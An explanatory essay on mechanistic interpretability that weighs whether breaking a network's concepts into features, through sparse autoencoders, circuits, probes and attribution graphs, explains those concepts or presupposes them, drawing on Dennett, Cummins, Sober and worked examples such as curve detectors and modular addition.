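# Whether breaking a model's concepts into component features explains them

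## What it means to break a model's concept into features

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs by identifying the network's internal parts and what each one does. Nobody writes the procedure that the network follows. Training adjusts its connection weights, which are numbers, until the outputs are good, so researchers have to work out the procedure afterwards. One common approach is to take a concept the network seems to have learned, such as "dog" or "Arabic text", and break it into smaller components called features. Whether this explains the concept or already assumes it is disputed.

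"Concept" here means the ability to sort things into a category and to use that sorting in other tasks. A person with the concept "dog" can tell dogs from cats and use that distinction, for instance by expecting a dog to bark or keeping chocolate away from it. Researchers also apply the word to models, but with reservations, because a model may sort things correctly and make little further use of the result.

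A researcher studying a network that recognises dogs in photographs might find a pattern of internal activity that grows stronger when a photograph contains a dog, call it the "dog" direction, and report that it consists of "snout", "fur" and "four legs". This example is simplified, but real claims come close to it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Zoom In* that one could see the image classifier InceptionV1 assemble a dog head from "eyes, snout, fur and tongue".

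When a researcher breaks a model's concept "dog" into components such as "snout", "fur" and "four legs", "dog" is the target concept, the one the decomposition is meant to explain. The decomposition sounds like an explanation because a snout is simpler than a dog, but foxes also have snouts, fur and four legs. If the "snout" component responds to the snouts of dogs but not those of foxes, it already distinguishes dogs from other animals, and the researcher still has to explain how. If it responds to all snouts alike, the model must distinguish dogs by the way it combines the components, and the researcher still has to explain that combination. The dispute is over whether a decomposition can ever explain the target concept fully.

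*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) takes its standard of explanation from the philosophy of science. A mechanistic explanation identifies parts and activities whose organisation produces the phenomenon. It also lets people work out what would change if they altered one of the parts, so a list of parts alone is not enough.

### Activations, directions and features

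A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called the layer's activation for that input. If the list has 500 entries, one can treat each photograph's activation as a point in a 500-dimensional space. A direction is a fixed line in this space along which the network may encode one property. For example, the further an activation lies along the "dog" direction, the stronger the signal for a dog.

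One way to find a direction is by subtraction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. The difference between the lists for "man" and "woman" gives a gender direction. Similarly, the average activation over dog photographs minus the average over other photographs would give a "dog" direction.

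Each neuron, one entry in the list, is also a direction, but many neurons don't stand for a single property, which makes interpretability much harder. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they found no subtle element common to all three. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues produced this effect in very small networks, including one given five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was rare, it stored more than two, with some interference between them.

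As a working definition, a feature is a direction or other internal component that researchers take to represent a property. The field has no agreed definition, and Elhage and colleagues considered three without committing to any.

Much of the field assumes that features add up. Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023), in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, write an activation a as a weighted sum of feature vectors:

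a = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₖfₖ

Each f is a direction, and each c is the amount of it present. In their example, the activation for a picture of a dog might be the sum of a "dog fur" feature, a "partial dog nose" feature, a "patch of grassy texture" feature and others that people would find harder to name.

The sum breaks up the activation for one input. It includes grass because there was grass in the picture, even though grass isn't part of the concept "dog." A claim about the concept needs a further step, such as showing which features recur across pictures of dogs, or rewriting the "dog" direction itself as a sum.

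Hänni and colleagues point out that in a space of d dimensions, one can typically write any activation as a combination of d randomly chosen directions. So the fact that "dog" equals some amount of "snout" plus some amount of "fur" plus a remainder is, by itself, just arithmetic. It becomes interesting only if there is some reason to prefer those directions to the alternatives.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence that activations add in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They ran an image network on a photograph of a dog, a photograph of a cat, and a photograph of both animals together. The sum of the activations for the separate photographs roughly equaled the activation for the joint one. The effect was statistically significant across ten such examples, and it was absent when they added the raw pixels instead. Because the finding concerns two concepts in one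 scene, it leaves open whether "dog" is itself a sum of component features.

### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" in the claim about the dog network is also ambiguous. Some researchers use it for something inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction. Others use it for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams and colleagues recommend a distinction that philosophers of mind have long used, between a vehicle, which is the internal item that represents something, and its content, which is what it represents. Vehicles affect one another inside the network, and their contents explain why they do so. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, makes nearly the same distinction, using "atom" for the direction and "feature" for what it represents.

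"The dog direction consists of snout, fur and four legs" combines two claims. The claim about vehicles is that the "dog" arrow in the network's space is roughly the sum of the "snout", "fur" and "four legs" arrows. The claim about content is that the network represents a dog as a thing with a snout, fur and four legs.

Either claim can be true without the other. In some word embeddings, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". That is a fact about vehicles, and it doesn't imply that being a queen consists in being a king with "man" replaced by "woman". Conversely, the content "bachelor" breaks up into "unmarried" and "man", but a network might well use a single direction for it with no trace of the two parts.

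A vehicle's content can be hard to determine. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a representation stand for cats rather than for dogs or cat-shaped things, and philosophers have rival theories about this. Suppose that most dogs in the training photographs stand on lawns. A direction that tracks green texture will then rise and fall with the presence of dogs, and a researcher could use it to guess, with some success, which photographs contain one. The direction carries correlational information about dogs, but it would need more than this to represent them. On the account that Williams and colleagues adopt, a representation must also have the function of encoding information about something, and the system must use it to produce suitable behaviour.

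### The sparse autoencoder

Since sums are cheap, researchers need a rule for choosing among them. The most widely used rule rests on a guess about the world, that of all the properties an input could have, any single input has only a few. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, puts the guess to work. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to understand, so that it rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In symbols, it approximates an activation x by

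x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a starting point that is the same for every input. Each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that direction on this input. A dictionary entry, with its direction and strength, is called a latent. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that many people prefer this word to "feature" because "feature" already has too many meanings. Another advantage of "latent" is that it leaves open whether the entry stands for anything.

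The strengths come from a simple calculation,

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

in which the SAE learns the weights wᵢ and the offset cᵢ. The maximum with zero means that a latent is either off or on to some positive degree, and never negative.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet by minimising, on average over many activations,

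‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The term on the left, the squared error, measures how far the reconstruction is from the real activation. The term on the right, the sparsity penalty, grows in proportion to the strength of each active latent, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more entries than the space has dimensions could reproduce each activation in countless ways, most of them useless to a reader. The error term is needed too, because switching every latent off would minimize the penalty. The penalty multiplies each latent's strength by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of its direction. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening all the directions to match.

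Suppose that "snout" and "fur" are two directions at right angles, each of length 1, and that in the training pictures they always occur together, both at strength 1. An SAE with one latent for each has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 per picture. An SAE with a single latent pointing halfway between them reproduces the same activations exactly, with a penalty of only √2, about 1.41. The training objective therefore favours the merged latent, which a researcher might well label "dog". If enough pictures contain fur without a snout, the objective favours separate latents instead. So whether an SAE returns "dog" or its supposed parts depends in part on which properties occur together in the training data.

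Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token (a word or piece of a word). The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. One latent responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

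Training produces a numbered list of directions, without labels. A person or another language model later labels a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and describing what they seem to have in common. Templeton and colleagues then used a second model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well such descriptions fitted the text.

### Three kinds of decomposition

People who speak of breaking a concept into features may be doing any of three rather different things.

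In a same-layer decomposition, the researcher rewrites the target's direction, or the activations in which it appears, as a sum of other directions in the same layer, as SAEs do. For a "dog" concept, those directions might represent parts of a dog (snout, fur, four legs), kinds of dog (greyhound, poodle), or a mixture of the two. Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and Sharkey and colleagues illustrate how a larger dictionary can replace one latent for cats with separate ones for Siamese, Persian and Maine coon.

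A sum of this sort describes how the network stores something at one stage, but not how the network computed it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that SAEs decompose the activations that go into and come out of a network's mechanisms, but not the mechanisms themselves. Smith gives the example of a direction for Arabic text. Finding one shows the format in which the network holds the information, but the direction might just detect Arabic letters, or it might be sensitive to Arabic grammar, which would be a very different achievement.

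A circuit decomposition goes after the computation. A circuit is a set of features, together with the weights between them, that computes a later feature or an output. In the simplest case a "dog" unit adds up the strengths of some features in the layer before, each multiplied by a weight, and outputs the result if it is above zero:

dog = max(0, snout + fur + legs − 2)

If each input runs from 0 to 1, the unit stays at zero when only two of the three are present and reaches 1 when all three are. This toy circuit imposes a condition, which a sum of directions does not. It would also respond to a fox, so a real circuit needs more inputs, some with negative weights. The dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues describe spans four layers. Through most of them it has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. At the end, units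 that respond to either pathway detect a dog's head whichever way it faces.

The remaining kind starts with the researcher listing concepts the network might be using, then looking for components that match them. Sharkey and colleagues call this general approach concept-based interpretability. The standard tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a human label from the network's activations. A researcher could collect photographs in which people have marked snouts, fur and legs, train a probe for each, and describe the "dog" direction in terms of the three directions the probes use. A successful probe shows that the activations correlate with the label. Showing that the network uses what the probe has found takes further work, usually altering the activations and observing how the output changes.

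### Three ways to presuppose the concept

A decomposition that relies on the target concept has not explained it, and the reliance can creep in at different places.

A component feature can already make the distinction that the whole concept makes. For example, a "snout" latent that is active on dogs' snouts but not on foxes' already distinguishes dogs from foxes.

An explanation can be circular because the labels for the component features already use the concept being explained. "Dog snout" uses "dog", as do "dog fur" and "partial dog nose" in the illustration by Hänni and colleagues. Breed labels are a less obvious case, because the word "greyhound" does not contain "dog", but it is hard to explain what a greyhound is without mentioning dogs.

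It can also lie in the method, when the researcher has already supplied the concept. An example would be a probe for "snout" trained on photographs from a folder marked "dogs".

These faults are independent. A latent labelled "dog snout" may respond to any long muzzle, and a better label would fix that. A latent labelled only "number 17" may be a good dog detector, and no change of label will help. Using the target is a fault only when the explanation itself depends on sorting photographs into dogs and non-dogs. Researchers can sort the photographs to locate the phenomenon, and they have to know what dogs are to ask how a network recognises them, just as a biologist has to know what digestion is before studying the stomach.

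Decompositions within a single layer are the most likely to use features that already depend on the concept they are meant to explain. "Snout" and "dog" are in the same activation, and by that layer the network may already have distinguished dogs from foxes. Writing "dog" as a sum of features doesn't rule out that the "snout" direction depends on that distinction.

Circuits have the advantage that their layers run in order, so an earlier layer cannot depend on a later one. Their weakness is that they rely on labels. A reader can't interpret a weight of 0.7 between two units until someone has named both units, and Olah and colleagues say that the weights become meaningful once one understands which features they connect. The component features can also leave much of a concept unexplained. The last step of the dog-head circuit combines "dog head facing left" and "dog head facing right" into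 "dog head". This explains why the network responds to dog heads facing either way, but leaves everything specific to dogs to be explained by the earlier layers.

Decompositions into supplied concepts are the most vulnerable to the fault in the method because the researcher chooses the concepts. An SAE is less vulnerable because its training uses no human labels, but Sharkey and colleagues observe that the latents it finds still depend on its training data.

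People who accept these distinctions still disagree about what a decomposition achieves. Some hold that it explains a concept when it shows how simpler features together sort inputs as the concept does, though none does so alone. Others hold that it leads to a regress, because each feature is one more thing the network has to recognise, and that recognition needs explaining too. A third group holds that it explains a concept only when it reaches parts that represent nothing, such as single weights and additions, because these leave no recognition to explain.

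## The case that decomposition explains

The regress objection is much older than neural networks. Philosophers of mind faced it when they tried to explain seeing or understanding with something inside the head that sees or understands. Daniel Dennett gave the best-known reply, and people who think decomposition explains a network's concepts can use it almost unchanged.

### Dennett's simpler homunculi

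Dennett (1978), in *Brainstorms*, presents the difficulty as an argument that psychology is impossible. To explain intelligent behaviour, psychology has to suppose that the mind contains representations. But something is a representation only for a user who interprets it, and the user needs beliefs, goals and some understanding. The user is then a homunculus, a little person in the head, whose understanding also needs explaining. Dennett calls this Hume's Problem. David Hume tried to do without an inner self by having each idea bring the next into consciousness by association, but Dennett thinks this could not have worked.

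Dennett answers that homunculi are a problem only if they have all the abilities they are meant to explain. He imagines a flow chart in which each box is a homunculus with one job. Inside each box is another flow chart, with simpler homunculi doing narrower jobs. Eventually the jobs, such as remembering whether to answer yes or no, become so simple that a machine can do them. Nothing at that level understands anything, so no understanding is left to explain and the regress stops.

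In another passage of the book, which Dennett (2008) quoted in *Competition in the brain*, the last homunculi are adders and subtractors that need only enough intelligence "to pick the larger of two numbers". Many neural networks are built from units like this, which add up their weighted inputs and output either the total or zero, whichever is larger. So every such network reaches Dennett's bottom level, including networks that nobody understands. It is harder to get from "dog" down to the adders by steps that a person can follow, each leading to something simpler.

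In 2008 Dennett still thought his picture was "basically right", but he regretted comparing the mind to a committee and neurons to machines. He now thought that neurons compete for energy, raw materials and influence, whereas a computer's circuits are all supplied with power evenly. His original version therefore fits artificial networks better than it fits brains.

He also describes a trade-off in which the rawer a representation is, the cleverer its user has to be. A user that receives only the pattern of light on the retina must do all the visual processing itself, while one that receives a heavily processed signal can be very simple. In the toy "dog" circuit that adds up "snout", "fur" and "legs", the last unit only has to add because earlier layers have already detected those features. Judging the decomposition therefore means considering both how little the last unit does and how much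 processing produced its inputs.

The reason the parts have to be simpler than the whole is less obvious than it looks. Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, notes that other sciences accept explanations in which a part has the same ability as the whole. For example, an organism may digest its food because a parasite inside it digests the food. That explains how a particular meal was digested, but not what digestion is. Similarly, a clever homunculus could in principle explain why someone sees the page in front of them now, but not what seeing is.

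Sober's distinction between a particular event and a type of event also applies to networks. The activity of a dog-head unit may adequately explain why a network labelled one photograph "dog", but it does not explain what the network's ability to recognise dogs consists in. A decomposition of the concept is supposed to explain that ability.

### Cummins's three measures

Dennett's condition rules out the worst explanations but doesn't help much in comparing the others. The most useful tool for comparing them is the philosopher Robert Cummins's account of functional analysis, which he developed further in his 1983 book *The Nature of Psychological Explanation*.

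Cummins (1975), in *Functional analysis*, starts from the idea that one can explain a capacity by breaking it into other capacities that add up to the original one when exercised in an organised way. He means organised in a way that a flow chart or program could specify. An assembly line can produce a car because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks happen in the right order. Someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe if no instruction needs special skill.

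Cummins contrasts this with explaining a capacity by a general law. Some objects rise when released under water. To explain this, it's enough to point out that they are less dense than water and apply Archimedes' principle, without breaking the rising into smaller abilities. Ideally, he thinks, the analysis of a complicated capacity continues until general laws can explain the capacities that remain.

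On his account an analysis is more interesting

- the less sophisticated the parts are compared with the whole,
- the more the parts differ in kind from the whole, and
- the more complex the organisation that joins them.

If the parts are much simpler than the whole and very different from it, the way they are organised has to account for the difference. Cummins's favourite example is the prospect of explaining how a machine that can only store ones and zeros can solve logic problems and recognise patterns.

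For contrast, he gives an analysis that is true but nearly worthless. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own noise (the heart makes the throbbing), and together the noises form the characteristic sound of a mammal's circulation. Here the parts do the same sort of thing as the whole, and there is hardly any organisation to describe.

Breaking "dog" into "greyhound", "poodle" and the other breeds looks a lot like the circulatory noise. A part is simpler only if its job takes less ability, and a breed detector's job doesn't clearly take less than a dog detector's, even though it covers fewer animals. A greyhound detector has to separate greyhounds from other thin, long-legged animals, and also from other dogs. A "dog head facing left" detector likewise covers fewer cases than a "dog head" detector but still has to tell dogs from foxes.

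Cummins admits that there is no sharp line here, only better and worse cases. This helps the view that decomposition explains, because it doesn't have to defend every decomposition that researchers publish. It also has an answer to the complaint that the parts always need explaining in turn. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists routinely treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity when they explain a larger system, even though ion channels explain the firing. An explanation can leave work for a lower level without being circular. (Whether any one level is the right one for a network is a separate dispute.)

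However, the three measures assess only how much an explanation would be worth if it were true. An analysis may describe a procedure that the network doesn't use. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer. Long division and repeated subtraction give the same answers, so researchers have to look inside a machine, or change a part of it, to find out which one it uses.

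### Cars and curves in InceptionV1

Early work on InceptionV1 popularized the idea of reading concepts off a network's weights. Olah and colleagues found a unit in a middle-to-late layer that responds to cars. InceptionV1 applies the same small grid of weights at every position in a picture, so the weights show both which parts matter and where each has to be. The car unit is activated by windows at the top of its grid and wheels at the bottom. It also receives input from a detector for car bodies.

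This analysis does reasonably well on organisation, since it matters that a car's windows are above its wheels. It does less well on the other two measures. A wheel takes less ability to recognise than a car, but recognising one still means recognising an object in a photograph. The car-body detector is a bigger problem, because telling the body of a car from the body of a van takes much of the ability that the analysis was meant to explain.

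*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) asks how the network builds the wheel, window and car-body features, since the circuit has moved the problem of car detection "back by one layer". It also asks what justifies ignoring the car unit's other connections, and how much of the unit's behaviour survives in the simplified circuit. A later automated search recovered the units of this circuit and found more car-detecting neurons in all three layers it covered, including the layer that contains the wheel and window units. If those neurons feed the car unit, some of the car detection happens before the step that the circuit describes.

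Curves are a better case. Olah and colleagues studied a family of units in an early layer that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each unit at its own orientation. Their main inputs are simpler curve detectors and line detectors in earlier layers. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation form a 5×5 grid, with the strong positive weights lying along the shape of the curve. At each point on the curve, the later unit's activation increases if the earlier detector finds a piece of curve running in the right direction. Detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the later unit. Curve units with other orientations have the same pattern of weights, rotated.

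A simplified version shows how much the arrangement does. Imagine a unit with three line detectors as its inputs:

| Position | Line needed for "(" | Line needed for ")" |
|---|---|---|
| Top | / | \ |
| Middle | \| | \| |
| Bottom | \ | / |

Both curves use the same three kinds of line. One opens to the right and the other to the left only because the lines are in different positions. A line detector doesn't need to respond to curvature.

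The real circuit is less tidy, because some of its inputs are already curve detectors. An explanation that stopped there would only move the problem back a layer, as with the car. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) continued down to the early layers, then tested their understanding by building the circuit from scratch in a separate network. A short program set the weights for hundreds of units across five layers, following their account of how lines combine into curves.

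They then tested both networks on synthetic curves, and the artificial curve units responded approximately as the natural ones did across a range of radii and orientations. The artificial version wasn't robust to colours and textures, though, and Olah and colleagues say they don't understand the role of many small weights in the original units. So the rewrite seems to capture the geometry of curve detection but miss some of what the original does in ordinary photographs. Researchers who later trained SAEs on the same early layers found more curve detectors, which filled gaps between the orientations of the known ones, so the list of parts was incomplete.

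A network that someone has written from the first layer upwards cannot contain a hidden part that already detects curves before the circuit has assembled them. The people who wrote the weights knew what a curve was, but that would matter only if the network contained such a part. On Cummins's measures the curve detectors therefore do much better than the car detector, though "curve" is also a much easier concept than "car".

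### Modular addition

The best example for this view comes from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value. On a 12-hour clock, for instance, 10 + 4 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small one-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113. Training used 30 per cent of the possible pairs, and the network eventually learned to answer the rest.

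When they examined the network, they found that it treats numbers as angles. It stores each number a as the cosine and sine of wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. The value of k sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. Adding two numbers now amounts to adding two angles, and there are standard identities for this:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

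sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network then has to turn the angle back into a number. For every possible answer c, it computes a score,

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which has its highest possible value, 1, when c is the right answer.

The 12-hour clock makes this easy to check by hand. With k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 4 is at 120 degrees and 10 is at 300 degrees. Their cosines are −0.5 and 0.5, and their sines are about 0.87 and −0.87. The identities give

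cosine of the sum = (−0.5)(0.5) − (0.87)(−0.87) ≈ 0.5

sine of the sum = (0.87)(0.5) + (−0.5)(−0.87) ≈ 0.87

The angle with this cosine and sine is 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, while 3 gets cos(30°), about 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

A score of 0.87 is close to 1, and with 113 numbers on the circle the gap between neighbours' scores would be tiny. Adding the scores from several values of k widens the gap. On the 12-hour clock, adding k = 5 raises the score of the right answer to 2 and lowers the score of the wrong answer 3 to zero, because cos(150°) is −0.87. The best wrong answer now gets 1. Nanda and colleagues found that their network used five frequencies. Removing these five reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other frequencies improved it slightly.

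But this account left one step unexplained. The identities require the network to multiply cosines and sines together, while the neurons in its middle layer can only add up their inputs and set negative totals to zero. The researchers ran every possible input and showed that the layer behaved as though it multiplied, but they didn't know how.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that small changes to a network's setup can lead it to learn quite different algorithms for modular addition. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) then explained what the middle layer does in "pizza" networks, where attention gives the two numbers equal weight.

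In these networks each neuron has its own starting angle φ. For a given frequency, its input is proportional to a sum of two waves:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

The right-hand side already contains the sum a + b, although only at half the required angle. The neuron then cuts off the negative half of the wave. A wave with its lower half missing is no longer a pure cosine. It contains, among other things, a component that oscillates twice as fast, and doubling the half angle gives the angle of a + b. The output weights pick out this component when the contributions of all the neurons come together. In the limit of very many neurons, with their starting angles spread evenly around the circle, the total becomes an integral. Writing u for w(a + b)/2 and v for wc,

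∫ max(0, cos(u + φ)) cos(v + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2u − v)

where φ runs once around the circle. Since 2u − v equals w(a + b − c), this is two-thirds of the score that the network needs. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, in the way that students learn to estimate an integral. When u and v are both zero, the exact answer is 0.67. Eight evenly spaced neurons give 0.79, and sixteen give 0.69.

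The factor 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) scales the whole signal. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the factor is zero for two numbers six hours apart, so the signal disappears. A network with several frequencies can still have a signal, because a pair of numbers that makes the factor zero at one frequency usually doesn't at another.

No part of this mechanism adds modulo 113. The network uses ordinary addition throughout, but ordinary addition doesn't wrap around. The cosines contain no information about sums, the neurons only cut off negative values, and each rectangle is useless on its own. This is one of the clearest fits to Cummins's account, because the parts are simpler than modular addition and different in kind, and most of the explanation lies in how they are organised.

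The network stores the numbers as points on a circle from the start, which partly explains why its addition is modular. But adding two numbers also requires a procedure for combining their positions. A clock face, for example, has the same circular order but no procedure for adding 4 and 10.

A better reservation is that modular addition is barely a concept in the relevant sense. The network only sorts pairs of numbers by their sum. There are just 12,769 pairs, so researchers can check every one. Mathematicians also knew the identities long before anyone looked for them in a network, whereas nobody has a formula for the concept of a dog. The example still refutes the claim that every decomposition must lead to a regress, because the decomposition explains an ability using parts that don't already have it. But it doesn't show that the concepts in a large model can be decomposed in the same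 way.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs are an attempt to do something similar for large language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses them to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. An attribution graph shows which features were active on one prompt and how strongly each affected the others and the model's next word.

Making such a graph requires a substitute for part of the model. In a transformer, attention moves information between words, and other layers process the information at each word separately. The researchers replaced these other layers with a network that resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce the layers' output rather than their input. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it had 30 million features. They also fixed the attention pattern at its values from the prompt, so that the direct effect of one feature on another is the first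 feature's strength multiplied by a weight. The graph included error terms for whatever the substitute failed to reproduce. It still had too many nodes to read, so the researchers removed the less important ones and grouped features with similar meanings.

In one example, when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model outputs "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital features then activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to take the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

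The tests used the original model, not the substitute. This matters because a substitute could reach the same answer by a different route, and so fail to explain how the original works. When the researchers suppressed one group of features, the groups that depended on it generally became weaker too, as the graph predicted. They also swapped the Texas features for features from other prompts. The model answered "Sacramento" when given California features and "Constantinople" when given features for the Byzantine Empire. These swaps shouldn't have worked if the model had only memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

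So the graph is good evidence of a real intermediate step. Whether it also breaks the model's ability into simpler parts depends on which ability is meant. For answering a two-step question, it does, with some qualifications. The model recalls which state Dallas is in, then recalls that state's capital, and neither step alone could answer the question. But both steps are still recall, so they don't differ much in kind from the whole, and their organisation is fairly simple, with one step feeding the next.

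The graph explains very little about the concept "Texas". It goes from "Dallas" to "Texas" in roughly one step, and the researchers labeled the Texas features that way because those features respond to text about Texas. Smith's doubt about a direction for Arabic text applies here too, since finding the feature doesn't show how much the model can do with it. Swapping Texas for California shows that the model uses the concept to find a capital, which is more than correlation, but it doesn't show what lets the model treat Houston, the Alamo and a drawl as having something in common. "Texas" is narrower than the whole question about Dallas, but it is still a full concept.

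Under Sober's distinction, an attribution graph explains a single event, the model's response to one prompt. Such an explanation can be useful even if its parts aren't simple, just as the parasite can explain why one meal got digested. To explain the model's grasp of Texas, researchers would have to find the features that recur across many prompts, as with the photographs of dogs, and then break those down. Methods that decompose the model's weights instead of its activations are meant to find mechanisms of this general sort.

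Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model is doing. In the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested the substitute without error terms on a smaller, 18-layer model. The largest version of the substitute chose the same next word as the original model on only half of the prompts. The error terms close this gap by definition, but they represent computation that nobody has interpreted.

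These gaps don't refute the case, because computation can be unexplained without presupposing the concept, and the unexplained share may shrink as methods improve. But we can't assume that the successful prompts are representative, because the failures may be exactly where the model's ability doesn't break into parts that people can name. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the underlying assumption as a conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable unless this is true. Modular addition supports the conjecture for a very small network, but a success rate of a quarter gives it much weaker support for a large one.

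Because the graph holds the attention pattern fixed, it also can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The score that determines how much one word attends to another depends on the activations at both words, so they could split it into contributions from pairs of features. This can explain why the model attended where it did, though it uses the same kind of labelled features as the earlier graphs.

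## The case that decomposition presupposes the concept

Someone who reads an attribution graph relies on labels such as "Texas" at every step. Critics give two arguments that decomposition also relies on the concept in a more serious way. People tend to confuse the two because both involve a regress, but answering one does not answer the other. The explanatory regress concerns detection. A "dog" feature can't explain how a network recognises dogs if something has to recognise the dog before the feature responds. The regress of content concerns what makes an internal state represent dogs, or snouts, at all.

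### The explanatory regress

Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind when he wrote his 2024 essay, aims this argument at what he calls the strong feature hypothesis, which combines two assumptions. The first is that a network represents things only as directions. Smith thinks there is considerable evidence for the much weaker claim that networks represent many things this way. The second assumption, monosemanticity, is that each direction stands for a single thing that people can understand without looking at the rest of the network. If both were true, a long enough list of labelled directions would completely describe what a network computes.

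Smith isn't sure how many researchers would defend the hypothesis in this form, but he thinks some research plans depend on it. One such plan is to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one.

The argument against the hypothesis goes as follows for the concept "Arabic text". (A feature "fires" when its strength rises above zero.)

1. The model applies the concept to a passage because its feature for Arabic text fires.
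2. The feature fires on the right passages only if something in the model detects Arabic text.
3. So the firing of the feature doesn't explain how the model detects Arabic text.

Up to this point the argument shows only that the explanation is unfinished, as most explanations are. The regress needs a further premise:

4. A model can detect something only if a feature for it fires.

The detection in premise 2 now requires an Arabic feature of its own, and the same question arises about what makes that feature fire.

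In a later review of his essay, Smith restated this objection by asking how a feature understands a concept, if a model understands the concept by activating that feature. He judged the objection "likely always fatal" to versions of the hypothesis that include monosemanticity, and said that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. The review offers no new experiment, so his verdict depends on the argument's premises.

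People who think that decomposition explains can accept the first three steps and deny premise 4, as Dennett did by proposing simpler homunculi. The hand-written curve circuit is a counterexample, because nothing in that network detects curves until a unit combines the signals of line detectors. Premise 4 also can't hold for every feature in a network that passes signals forward through a fixed number of layers, because the earliest features have only raw inputs and weights before them.

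A supporter of the strong feature hypothesis could also drop premise 4 and say that a model detects one thing using features for other things. For example, it might detect Arabic text using features for Arabic letters and common Arabic words. This isn't circular, but a catalogue of features leaves out the weights, additions and cut-offs at zero that combine those features. In the modular addition network, these steps provide most of the explanation, and it's hard to see what human concept could match one neuron's thin rectangle.

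The regress therefore seems "fatal" to the claim that understanding a concept consists in activating a labelled feature, but the word is too strong for the claim that every direction has a human meaning while circuits do the computing. That second claim leads to no regress, though it leaves the explanation incomplete until someone describes the circuits. Whether every direction has a human meaning is an empirical question that the argument can't settle.

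### Letters or grammar

From a label alone, a reader can't tell how much detection remains to explain. The label "Arabic text" fits both of the features that Smith contrasts, the one that checks for letters and the one that is sensitive to grammar. On most of the text a model sees, the two would fire together, but they come apart on less usual text:

| Text | Letter checker | Grammar-sensitive feature |
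|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Arabic | fires | fires |
| Persian, which uses a version of the Arabic alphabet | fires | doesn't fire |
| Arabic typed in Latin letters | doesn't fire | fires |
| Arabic words in random order | fires | fires weakly or not at all |

The letter checker has a short explanation. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, and the feature adds up weights that are high for tokens containing Arabic letters. A grammar-sensitive feature has to respond to relations between words, such as whether an adjective has the same gender as its noun. An explanation of it has to cover how the model finds the noun and the adjective and compares them. Smith thinks this would be much harder to explain mechanically. Step 3 of the argument therefore holds for both features, but it leaves far more unexplained in the grammatical one.

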